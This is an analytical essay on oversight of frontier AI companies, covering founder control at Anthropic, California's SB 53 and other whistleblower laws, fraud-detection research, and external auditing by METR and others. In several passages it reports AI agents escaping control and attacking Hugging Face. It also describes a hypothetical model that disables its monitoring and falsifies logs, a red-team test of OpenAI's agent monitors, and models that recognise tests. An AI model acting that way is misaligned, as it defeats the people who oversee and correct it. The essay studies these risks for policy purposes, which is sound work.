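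The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board. Its trustees may not directly hold shares in the company, so a falling share price should not sway them. The seven founders hold a single special share through a joint company, and it carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which they can do without losing that vote. The founders' control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the joint company for 90 days.

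Anthropic's structure protects a cautious board from investors better than OpenAI's did in practice. If Anthropic's directors delayed a profitable model, angry shareholders could sell their shares but not elect a new board majority. The pledge also reduces the founders' financial reason to rush.

It offers less protection against the founders themselves. Even if four of the seven left, the remaining three would still control a majority of the vote on most matters. Altman had no such power in 2023 and still got his job back. If a trust-elected board tried to dismiss Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, it would face a founder who shares that control and quite possibly has the loyalty of the staff. The trust's powers have no end date, but they can be amended, so their strength also depends on who could change them during a dispute.

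No clause in the filing can oblige employees to stay or a cloud company to keep supplying chips. OpenAI's board had these two weaknesses, and Anthropic's directors would have to address them before a crisis. They could start by making sure staff know who the trustees are and what would lead them to act.

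## Whistleblower law: California's SB 53 and the alternatives

The employees who have warned about OpenAI since 2024 had little help from the law. American whistleblower statutes mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, and an AI model can be dangerous without anyone breaking the law. Suppose a researcher finds that an unreleased model can guide an amateur through making a pathogen, and that her company guards the model poorly. Unless a statute requires better security, she has no violation to report, and in most of the United States her employer can dismiss her for complaining.

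No single federal law fills this gap, as Sayidali and colleagues explain. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only from government employees. Laws for private-sector workers each cover a particular kind of wrongdoing, and Congress passed the main financial ones only after disasters, Sarbanes-Oxley after the collapse of Enron and Dodd-Frank after the 2008 crisis. Most states protect only reports of illegal acts, though New York also protects reports of danger.

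A legislature can close the gap by protecting people who report a danger, or by giving companies new duties so that neglecting a danger becomes a violation that staff can report. California did both in SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, but it protects far fewer people for reporting a danger than for reporting a violation.

### The whistleblower clauses

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies these clauses to every frontier developer, meaning anyone who has trained or started to train a model above the law's compute threshold. In January 2026, OpenAI and xAI were the only companies publicly known to have done so, according to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI. The list has probably grown since. Companies seldom publish how much compute they use, so some employees may not know whether the law applies to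 their employer.

The law gives special protection to a "covered employee", someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI points out that nobody yet knows whom this definition covers. Theft of a model's weights can be a critical safety incident, so a court could include everyone who works on information security. It could instead limit the definition to the few people on a team that handles catastrophic risks.

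To be protected, a covered employee must have "reasonable cause to believe" either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the rules SB 53 sets for developers. She does not have to be right or wait for anyone to get hurt. The text covers foreseeable risks, so San Francisco Public Press, a local news outlet that investigated how the law passed, is too harsh when it states in a table that the law gives no protection before harm occurs.

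Under SB 53, a covered employee may report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, her managers, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate or fix the problem. The company may not punish her for reporting or use a confidentiality agreement to stop her. The list does not include journalists or outside safety researchers, so the law would not protect the kind of outside contact that OpenAI objected to when it dismissed three researchers in October 2026.

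Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company must give the person who made a report monthly updates and share reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with those accused in the report. This could help with warnings that stall before they reach a company's leadership, as OpenAI's did in May 2026. But the agents attacked Hugging Face less than seven weeks after that first warning, so a quarterly report might have reached the board too late.

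LawAI found that an employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but that the ban on retaliation protects her only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. Someone who sincerely reports a weak suspicion could therefore use the channel properly and have no claim under these clauses if the company identified and punished her.

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. She must first show that her report probably contributed to her treatment. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons. While the case is pending, a judge can order the company to stop retaliating. In deciding whether to do so, the judge must consider whether the company's conduct would deter other employees from speaking up. If she wins, the court can make the company pay her legal fees.

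The state's fines are a much weaker deterrent. California's maximum fine for retaliation is $10,000 per violation, or 0.002% of $500 million. Damages could cost a company far more, especially if they include lost equity. The median engineer at Anthropic earns about $557,000 a year, of which 44% to 57% is equity, according to self-reported data cited in *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a best-practice guide from two non-profits, the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA). SB 53 doesn't mention lost equity as a remedy, but Ganz and Koch think existing case law would probably let an employee recover it.

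### A company's promises become reportable

SB 53 also requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and they must report certain incidents to the state. Breaking any of these rules violates California law, so the state's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects any employee who reports it to a government agency.

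This is a clever way to cover dangers that break no law. If a company promises to test every model before its staff use it widely, and then skips a test, an engineer who has never worked on safety can report the broken promise. LawAI considers the wider range of reportable problems the law's major success. The weakness is that each company writes its own framework, so a company that promises only to "consider appropriate testing" gives its employees very little to report.

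### What the late amendments removed

Earlier drafts were broader. A California Legislature analysis describes a version that protected any employee, regardless of job, who reported a critical risk or misleading statements about one. Some drafts also included contractors, board members and corporate officers.

Amendments in early September 2025, days before the final votes, narrowed the bill. They removed contractors from the whistleblower clauses, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's official analysis, *SB 53* (2025). They also counted some kinds of critical safety incident only if they had caused actual harm, and cut the maximum penalty for breaking the bill's main rules from $10 million to $1 million. The revenue threshold for a large developer rose from $100 million to $500 million, so fewer companies would need an anonymous reporting channel.

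Several early supporters of the law were disappointed with it. San Francisco Public Press reports that contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry and do much of the testing of models for dangerous behaviour. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, said that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to show that a danger was large enough. The law's "reasonable cause" standard makes this less of a problem than she suggests, but a nervous employee may not want to risk their career on a court's view of what was reasonable.

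LawAI criticises the threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries for the same reason. Read literally, it excludes a risk of 49 deaths. The harm must also come from a single incident, so a model that killed hundreds of people one at a time might not qualify. New York's whistleblower law can cover a serious danger to just one person.

The definition of catastrophic risk has another gap, which matters for the coup scenarios. The definition covers a model that gives expert help with weapons of mass destruction, commits serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. A model that secretly obeys its developer's chief executive may do none of these. LawAI notes that a cyberattack of any size falls outside the definition if a human directs the model to carry it out. Yet a whistleblower could do the most good by reporting a plan to build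 in a secret loyalty, because exposure would probably stop it.

Supporters of the final text defend it as a compromise. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, said that protecting too many people could lead more of them to use the protections unfairly against companies. He also took companies' concerns about trade secrets seriously. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the bill, called the law a bold new step because it protects people who report practices that may be legal. San Francisco Public Press counters that federal aviation, car and railway laws have done this for years and also cover contractors.

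Protecting trade secrets is a poor reason to exclude contractors. A contractor who reports to the Attorney General gives nothing to a competitor, and the law already exempts covered employees' reports from public-records requests. A better reason is that another broad bill might have been vetoed, leaving California with no law. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed Wiener's broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024 after heavy industry opposition.

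### One hidden incident, three people

Suppose that during ordinary work, a model disables its own monitoring and falsifies its logs, in a way that clearly raises the risk of a catastrophe. This counts as a critical safety incident even though nobody has been hurt. The company discovers it on 1 March and has 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services, but its managers decide not to report it.

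A safety evaluator on the company's staff finds out. She is almost certainly a covered employee, and on 10 March she can already report the danger to the Attorney General. From 17 March she can also report that the company has missed its deadline. Reporting to the Office of Emergency Services is riskier for her. It seems the obvious choice because it accepts incident reports, even from members of the public, but the whistleblower clauses do not list it as a recipient. The general statute protects her if she tells that office about the missed deadline, because it covers reports of violations to any government agency, but it may not protect her if she reports only the danger.

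An engineer who works on the company's data systems sees the same logs. On a narrow reading of the law, he isn't a covered employee. On 10 March the company hasn't yet missed the deadline, and SB 53 doesn't protect him for reporting the danger alone. From 17 March he can report the missed deadline to either office. But he needs reasonable cause to believe the company didn't report the incident, and its reports to the state are confidential, so he may not know. LawAI thinks this uncertainty has a useful side effect, because it gives a company that has reported an incident a reason to tell its staff.

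The third person works for an outside firm that the company pays to test its models. She may understand the incident better than either of the others, but LawAI concludes that SB 53 gives evaluation firms no protection from retaliation. She can still write to the Office of Emergency Services as a member of the public. The general statute might stop her own employer from punishing her for reporting a violation, but the AI company could cancel the testing contract. SB 53's ban on gagging clauses also applies only to covered employees. Her managers will know this and may discourage her from saying anything.

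These examples assume a fairly clear case, but real warnings are often unclear. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents hadn't injured anyone, and an employee might have struggled to argue that they could cause a billion dollars of damage. Sayidali and colleagues think it is unclear whether current law would have protected someone who warned the government before the attack.

### The federal bill, European law and the best-practice guide

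The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a proposed federal law, would make some of these distinctions unnecessary. Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with senators from both parties. It would protect current and former employees and contractors throughout the AI industry, and it has no threshold of 50 deaths. A worker could report a security flaw that could let somebody steal advanced AI, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

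The evaluator and the engineer could have used this bill on 10 March if they reasonably believed the company was failing to deal with the danger. They could also have gone to any member of Congress. The bill would protect the outside tester from her own employer, but probably not from the AI company, because it restrains only those who pay a worker for her work.

Twenty-two groups have written in support of the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. But as of June 2026, Legisletter's *S. 1792*, a page that tracks the bill, showed no action since the bill went to a committee on the day Grassley introduced it. In June, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons filed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The amendment was still only a proposal in August.

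A 2019 EU directive protects people who report breaches of many EU laws, and since August 2026 it has covered the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The directive doesn't protect reports of danger as such, but the AI Act requires makers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring a danger can itself be a breach. The directive also covers people who work for a company's suppliers, which would include the outside tester.

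| | AI Whistleblower Protection Act | EU rules | AIWI and CARMA guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Bill; in committee as of June 2026 | Cover the AI Act since August 2026 | Recommendations, July 2026 |
| Who is protected | Current and former employees and contractors | Anyone who learns of a breach through work, including suppliers' staff; relatives and colleagues at risk of retaliation | All workers, board members, outside evaluators, and close relatives |
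| What they may report | Violations of federal law, neglected dangers, and security flaws | Breaches of the AI Act, including likely future ones | Violations, and dangers of any kind to health, safety or national security |
| To whom | Managers, regulators, law enforcement, Congress | Employer or authorities; the public in some cases | Managers, regulators, law enforcement, Congress |
| Remedies and penalties | Job back, double back pay, damages | Employer must justify its action; national law sets compensation and penalties | Double back pay, lost equity, visa protection, fines linked to revenue, criminal penalties |
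| Official deadlines | Worker may go to court if the Labor Department hasn't decided in 180 days | Acknowledge a report in 7 days; respond in 3 months, or 6 in some cases | Set deadlines for acknowledgement and response |

The EU rules have a gap for unreleased models. The AI Act mostly exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, along with military and national security uses. If a company never sells its most dangerous model, its staff might therefore have no breach to report.

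Some of the guide's proposals address pressures particular to AI companies. Many researchers work in the United States on visas that depend on their job, so a dismissal can force them to leave before their case reaches a court. The guide proposes letting them stay temporarily. It also proposes protecting "duty speech", or warnings given as part of someone's job. Without this protection, a company could argue that a safety evaluator who reports a danger is only doing her work and isn't a whistleblower. Under California's general whistleblower statute, that argument already fails, but the new clauses in SB 53 don't repeat the rule.

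The guide does not recommend protecting people who go to the press, on the grounds that this would be unprecedented in the United States. Yet AIWI has also proposed amending the federal bill to protect public disclosure when other routes have failed or the danger is imminent. This proposal is closer to EU law and to what "A Right to Warn" called for in 2024. Such protection would matter most if the authorities already knew of a danger and did nothing.

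In October 2026, members of both parties introduced a narrower federal bill to protect people who report wrongdoing that falls under the Federal Trade Commission. Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026) announced it. The commission polices deceptive business practices, so the bill might help an employee whose company lied to customers about safety, but it would be less useful if the company had not lied.

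### How much corporate wrongdoing do insiders expose?

Ganz and Koch call whistleblower protections "extremely effective", citing figures that they expose 40% of fraud in other industries, compared with 16.5% for internal audits. The figures come from a law review article and appear to originate in a survey of professional fraud examiners. Such surveys count tips from customers and suppliers as well as employees. They also deal mainly with people who steal from their employer, whom managers are usually glad to catch, while an employee who reports the managers is in a harder position.

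A better comparison is *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), in which the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 cases of alleged fraud at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They started from shareholder lawsuits, removed those that looked frivolous, and traced who had first brought each fraud to light. Employees did so in 17% of the cases, auditors in 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 7%. Of the employees whose names became known, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure, or had seen their duties change significantly.

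These percentages cover only detected frauds. In a later paper, *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), the same economists estimated how many stay hidden. They used the 2002 collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. Its former clients had to find new auditors, and journalists, investors and regulators examined them unusually closely. If those clients had been no more dishonest than other companies, any additional fraud found among them would show how much normally goes undetected.

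For example, if close scrutiny exposes three frauds for every one found at similar companies, then normal scrutiny catches at most a third, which is about what they found. The true share could be lower, because some fraud at the former Andersen clients may also have gone undetected. They also estimated that about 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in a given year, with a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 14%.

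If a third of frauds come to light and employees expose 17% of those, employees expose only about 6% of all frauds. This estimate is rough because the two papers use different methods, and it leaves out employees who persuaded their managers to stop before anyone outside heard of the problem. Still, it is a reason not to rely on insiders to expose wrongdoing, even in an industry where fraud is clearly illegal.

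### What cash rewards change

The United States pays some whistleblowers. Under the False Claims Act, a person who sues a company for defrauding the government can receive 15% to 30% of the money recovered. Since 2011, the SEC has paid whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects in cases worth more than $1 million.

Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where the government is a major customer and the False Claims Act often applies, against 14% in other industries. The Act's financial rewards for whistleblowers are a plausible explanation, but health care differs in other ways too. For example, a nurse who sees false bills may have better evidence than an office worker in another industry.

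Later studies tried to isolate the effect of the rewards. *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (2022), by Philip Berger and Heemin Lee, used companies that had already faced whistleblower rewards under state laws as a comparison group, because the SEC programme changed less for them. The likelihood of accounting fraud fell by 12% to 22% at the newly exposed companies relative to this group. In *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?* (2023), Jetson Leder-Luis studied Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people. He compared spending on the treatments involved in successful lawsuits with an estimate of what it would have been without them. Cases that recovered $1.9 billion saved the programme nearly $19 billion over five years, mostly because other providers stopped making similar claims.

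These are good reasons to think that rewards work, at least against fraud. Rewards would be hard to copy for AI safety, because a dangerous model may not produce any money to share. Neither SB 53 nor the federal AI bill offers one. If California paid a whistleblower 30% of its maximum penalty of $1 million, the reward would be $300,000, about 15% of the equity that Daniel Kokotajlo risked when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. To offer larger rewards, a legislature would need much larger penalties, or a fund that pays for useful warnings whether or not anyone is fined.

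No comparable figures exist yet for AI whistleblowers. From January 2027, California's Attorney General must produce a yearly anonymised report on warnings from covered employees. These reports should at least show whether anyone uses the law.

### Classified projects and fast harms

The fraud studies don't cover secret state programmes. They rely on lawsuits, published accounts and government billing records, which a classified project is unlikely to provide. An insider on such a project also risks prison, not just dismissal, for telling someone who isn't authorised to know. American law lets people with security clearances take some complaints to inspectors general or to the intelligence committees of Congress, but those officials may be unable to tell anyone else, and some may have supported the project from the start.

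The new AI laws add little in such cases. SB 53 excludes risks from lawful federal activity, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and the federal government. The EU directive leaves national rules on classified information in place. If a government took over frontier AI development, as some proposals recommend, many employees these laws now protect could lose that protection.

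Speed is a separate problem. A fraud can go on for years, and a whistleblower who exposes it in the third year still saves investors money, which the studies count as a success. If an AI system could copy itself to outside computers within days, a report is useful only if someone reads it, believes it and acts on it before that happens. An authority warned about the agents that attacked Hugging Face could have taken a week to acknowledge the warning, responded after the attack was over, and still met the EU's deadlines.

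Deterrence could work faster, because a manager who expects employees to talk may decide not to hide a problem. That makes Berger and Lee's result more relevant to AI than the statistics on who exposes fraud. But fraudsters know they are breaking the law, whereas the OpenAI staff who let a hacking test continue in June 2026 seem to have thought it was under control. Fear of a whistleblower would probably not have changed their minds.

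## Outside auditors: what they may see and who pays them

Whistleblower laws help only if an employee notices a danger and is willing to risk their job to report it. External auditors, who examine a company's models, records or safeguards, can search for dangers deliberately and have no job at the company to lose. Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, as Huo (2026) reports in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, although critics question the evaluators' independence and the state of their science. An auditor's usefulness depends heavily on who chooses it and what the company lets it see.

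### Four kinds of audit

The most familiar kind of outside audit tests a finished model, usually just before release. METR published a summary of its test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026. Less than three weeks later, agents running on Sol took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Even a perfect test of Sol would have missed most of the danger. According to Jackson and Ford's *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (2026), about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased OpenAI model.

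An auditor can also review a company's written argument that its models are safe enough. METR did this for part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and published its review on 8 May. By then, Anthropic's staff had been using the more capable Mythos Preview for ten weeks. Other auditors investigate incidents. Finally, a company can give outsiders standing access, so they can read internal records and question staff without needing a new invitation each time.

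| Kind of audit | Example from METR's work in 2026 | Steps of oversight it can serve | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a finished model | GPT-5.6 Sol, June | Noticing dangerous abilities before release | Staff may already be using the model |
| Reviewing safety claims | Anthropic's February risk report | Noticing weak arguments, and reporting them if the review is public | The company decides what to make claims about |
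| Investigating an incident | Hugging Face attack, August | Reporting what happened to people who could prevent a repeat | The harm has already happened |
| Standing access to records | Three-week visits to Anthropic and OpenAI come closest | Noticing and reporting a danger while there is time to act | Requires the most trust and the best security |

None of these lets the auditor decide what to do or enforce a decision. An auditor has that power only if a company, a customer or a law makes the auditor's approval a condition of going ahead.

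For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR examined the risk that AI agents inside a company might act against it. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used them, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It published this conclusion by June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face. An outside body had therefore publicly reported the general danger, but the companies still had to decide what to do about it.

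### METR's terms of access at OpenAI

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI gave outsiders access for the investigation of the Hugging Face attack and, separately, for a test of the system it uses to monitor its own agents. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes the test.

| | Investigation of the attack | Test of the monitoring system |
|---|---|---|
| Who was admitted | Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research | One employee each from METR and Redwood Research |
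| Time on site | Six days, over three visits | Three weeks, 21 July to 11 August |
| What they could read | Agents' transcripts and messages, mostly from 7–13 July | OpenAI's code, internal documents, and the monitors' instructions and settings |
| Contact with staff | Tomek Korbak was the technical contact; OpenAI's own investigation was out of scope | Interviews with about a dozen researchers and engineers |
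| What they could not see or did not cover | The main model, earlier incidents in training, a later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and planned fixes | Changes to the monitoring that were still in progress |
| Who controlled publication | METR wrote the report; OpenAI could redact information | A 61-page report went to OpenAI staff; METR published a public account on 22 October |

OpenAI planned to give the investigators of the attack two days, then invited them back twice because their data had gaps. Greenblatt wrote that the team's understanding of the attack "shifted greatly" on the final visit, when they obtained much more complete records. If OpenAI had kept to its original plan, three capable and honest investigators might have published a seriously mistaken account.

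OpenAI also chose the period the investigators studied. Jackson and Ford report that the investigators could examine events from 26 June onwards, while METR states that the investigators concentrated on 7–13 July. Either way, the warning that OpenAI staff saw in late May was outside their remit. They could examine how the agents behaved but not why OpenAI had failed to stop them, which is the more important question for assessing the company's oversight.

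The investigators also depended on OpenAI for their tools. The AI agents that analysed transcripts for them ran mostly on Sol, the same model that ran some of the agents in the attack. In one case, an analysis agent described a plainly deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive, though the investigators had no evidence that it did so on purpose. If a future model deliberately hid its copies' misconduct, this method could fail badly. Using models from several developers would reduce that risk.

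METR writes that, apart from what the report notes, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. This is useful because readers can at least tell where information is missing. METR had agreed to similar terms for its Frontier Risk Report. Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* quotes METR as saying that the companies could approve which private evidence it disclosed but had no editorial control.

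The team testing the monitoring system had much deeper access and found several previously unknown weaknesses. OpenAI told METR that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting the safeguards it relies on in practice, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026). METR called the exercise a pilot of deep access, not an attempt at full public transparency. The full report went to researchers and security staff, who may not have had the power to delay a model. Auditors who find something urgent also need a route to the board or a regulator.

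### What METR told the Senate

On 30 September, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on attacks by AI agents. Its chairman, Josh Hawley, said that Sam Altman had declined an invitation to testify (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). METR's president, Chris Painter, testified that it was "critical that policymakers are armed with reliable, factual information" about what AI systems have been observed to do (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

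Evaluators can supply that information only if companies keep records and share them. According to The Decoder, METR had proposed in July that companies log incidents of misbehaviour and let outsiders investigate or review the most serious. After the Hugging Face investigation, Cotra argued that the public shouldn't have to rely on companies to volunteer.

### An experiment with polluting factories

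Nobody has run an experiment like this on AI companies, but there is a very good one on factories. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked for two years with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Since 1996, the state had required factories with high potential to pollute to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution, and reported to the regulator. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports. But the plants still chose and paid their auditors. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently skipping some of the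 measurements.

The researchers took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly placed about half under a new system. It had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
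4. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' earned more. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

To check how honest auditors were under the old system, the colleges also repeated readings at some of the other plants without warning them. There, 29% of audit readings falsely showed pollution below the legal limit. Many were just below it, where they looked plausible and attracted little attention. Under the new system, the rate was 23 percentage points lower, or about 6%.

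In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. These firms reported more truthfully when a plant could not choose or pay them, so the new system did not simply attract more honest people.

Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations. If pollution levels followed a bell curve, a fall of that size would move a plant from the middle of the range to about the 42nd percentile. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties, which included having a plant's electricity cut off, for plants far above the limit. Honest audits reduced air and water pollution because the reports went to someone who could punish the plants.

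The experiment can't show how much each part of the reform contributed, because every plant in the new system got all the parts. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. For example, rechecks do little if an auditor still needs a reputation for leniency to win work. The researchers also caution that the results may not apply to other industries. Pollution is easier to audit than AI, since an auditor can measure it and compare the figure with a legal limit.

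### Which of these features AI audits have

METR's arrangement with OpenAI combined features of both systems in Gujarat.

| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system | METR at OpenAI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | Random assignment | OpenAI |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund | METR's donors; OpenAI gave free use of its models |
| Who rechecked the work | Normally nobody | Engineering colleges | No independent body |
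| Reward for accuracy | None | Higher pay in the second year | Reputation |
| Who could act on the findings | The regulator, which did not trust them | The regulator | Mainly OpenAI |
| False reports | 29% | About 6% | Unknown |

METR accepted no payment for investigating the attack, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. It is also not short of money, having raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But it used OpenAI's models for free, and estimated that this use would have cost about $400,000 at normal prices. METR needed the models for the work, and the free access seems unlikely to have made its report more favourable to OpenAI.

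Evaluators' dependence on future access is a bigger concern. A plant in Gujarat could replace a strict auditor, and OpenAI can likewise decline to invite an evaluator back. An evaluator whose work depends on access to the best models would then lose a great deal, even if it never took a fee.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which has more than 100 signatories, welcomes calls from company leaders for outside evaluators to work inside their companies and proposes rules for that work. The signatories want evaluators to have full control over what they write and accept no payment that depends on their findings. They also say AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators, or do other significant business with them. Each company would admit several evaluation organisations and let them explain where they disagree. Using several organisations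 is a partial substitute for the rechecks in Gujarat, although a second opinion is weaker if the company has chosen both teams.

Joe Bak-Coleman, a critic of the forum, thinks these organisations are too close to the industry to be independent. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), he points to shared funders and to people who move between companies, charities and evaluators. One member organisation's chief executive, for example, used to be OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), he argues that the employment check in the forum's detailed standard misses recent jobs and pending job offers, that donors may have undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and that the standard can't prevent companies from using future access as leverage.

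These connections don't show that any particular finding is false, and METR has published findings that embarrass OpenAI. But a few critical reports don't prove that an evaluator is unbiased. In Gujarat, researchers needed someone else to repeat the auditors' measurements before they could tell how often the auditors lied. Until someone does the same for AI audits, METR's critics and defenders can't settle whether it is biased.

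Better disclosure rules would help, but Gujarat's old system had sensible rules on certification and rotation, and auditors still misreported. Changing who chooses and pays auditors seems more promising. AI companies could pay into a common fund, with an independent body assigning the auditors. If the companies that have promised the White House to hire auditors choose and pay them directly, they will recreate the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

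### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much an audit can prove. Miles Brundage, a former policy adviser at OpenAI, founded AVERI, a non-profit that promotes independent audits of AI companies.

| Level | What auditors can do | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Judge particular systems, relying heavily on information from the company | The best current practice; proposed baseline for frontier AI |
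| AAL-2 | See more private information, rely less on the company's statements, and examine risks across the company | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Take still less on trust and cover the company's systems, processes and risks more fully | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The main change from AAL-1 to AAL-2 is that auditors examine the whole company as well as its models. They would look at how the company uses AI internally, protects its secrets and makes safety decisions. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see records of how a company allocates its compute, which might reveal a large undisclosed training run. Access during the July visit to OpenAI was almost as deep as at AAL-2, but it covered only one system.

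The Decoder describes AAL-4 as "treaty-grade", which suggests that governments could rely on it to check each other's declared data centres, but it would not reveal undeclared ones.

Brundage and colleagues also propose safeguards for independence. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, and people would have to wait before moving between a company and its auditor. Standard terms would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. A separate body would oversee the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, as an American board created after the Enron scandal does for auditors of company accounts. The paper calls for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, but does not say that audits of AI companies must wait until one is found.

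Their publication plan would fix a weakness in the OpenAI visit. The public would get a summary or redacted report, while boards, executives and in some cases regulators would get the full version. This would protect a company's secrets from competitors and still get serious warnings to people who could act on them.

### Are there enough auditors?

Few people outside the companies understand frontier models well enough to audit them. Three investigators had six days to work out what roughly 1,200 agents had done. AVERI, which aims to set standards for the whole field, was raising money in January 2026 for a staff of 14.

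A commentary in Fortune (2026) replies that a legal requirement would create the profession. It argues that the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would attract engineers, security researchers and eventually insurers, much as demand for financial audits created a large industry. This is plausible over several years, but a rushed law could produce many bad auditors before it produced enough good ones. In Gujarat, the problem was the auditors' incentives. The state had enough certified auditors, and more of them volunteered for the new system than it could use.

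Strict independence rules also make the shortage worse, because many of the people who know how these companies work learned it by working there. A waiting period for former employees seems better than a permanent ban. Brundage and colleagues suggest that small organisations could combine their expertise, with one team checking a company's computer security while another tests its models.

### Could auditors leak what they see?

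An auditor who can read a company's code is an attractive target for thieves. In August 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents. Attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public AI models, and later probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but a foreign intelligence service might well try harder.

Companies already show secrets to financial auditors, possible buyers and hired hackers who test their defences. Brundage and colleagues propose similar arrangements for AI. A few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises, and AI tools could summarise records that outsiders should not see directly. METR's investigators worked on site at OpenAI for similar reasons. Working on site protects the company's secrets, but it also lets the company control the building, the computers and the schedule. An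 agreement should therefore settle in advance what the auditor can access and what happens if the investigation needs more time.

### Would an audit make people too confident?

A favourable audit could make a dangerous company look safe. Investors trusted Enron's accounts partly because Arthur Andersen had approved them. Brundage and colleagues warn that an AI audit can also become misleading within days or weeks, for example after a change to the model or the software around it. The public account of OpenAI's monitoring appeared three months after the version it described.

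They want each conclusion to state the conditions under which it holds and to expire automatically when those conditions change. A new release or a serious incident would trigger another review, and automated checks would monitor for smaller changes. Stating the level of assurance would also help, since readers may assume that "audited" means more than it does.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found some form of accountability in all 12 published company policies it examined. But that category includes intentions to set up oversight, and vague promises of this kind deserve particular caution because a company can intend to consult outsiders without setting a date, showing them any documents or letting them block a decision.

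### What if a model recognises the test?

In a conversation in April, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed what they called the "Volkswagen problem". Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. An AI company could cheat similarly by giving evaluators a safer version of its model than the one its staff use. A model might also detect a test and behave well until it ended, without anyone at the company knowing.

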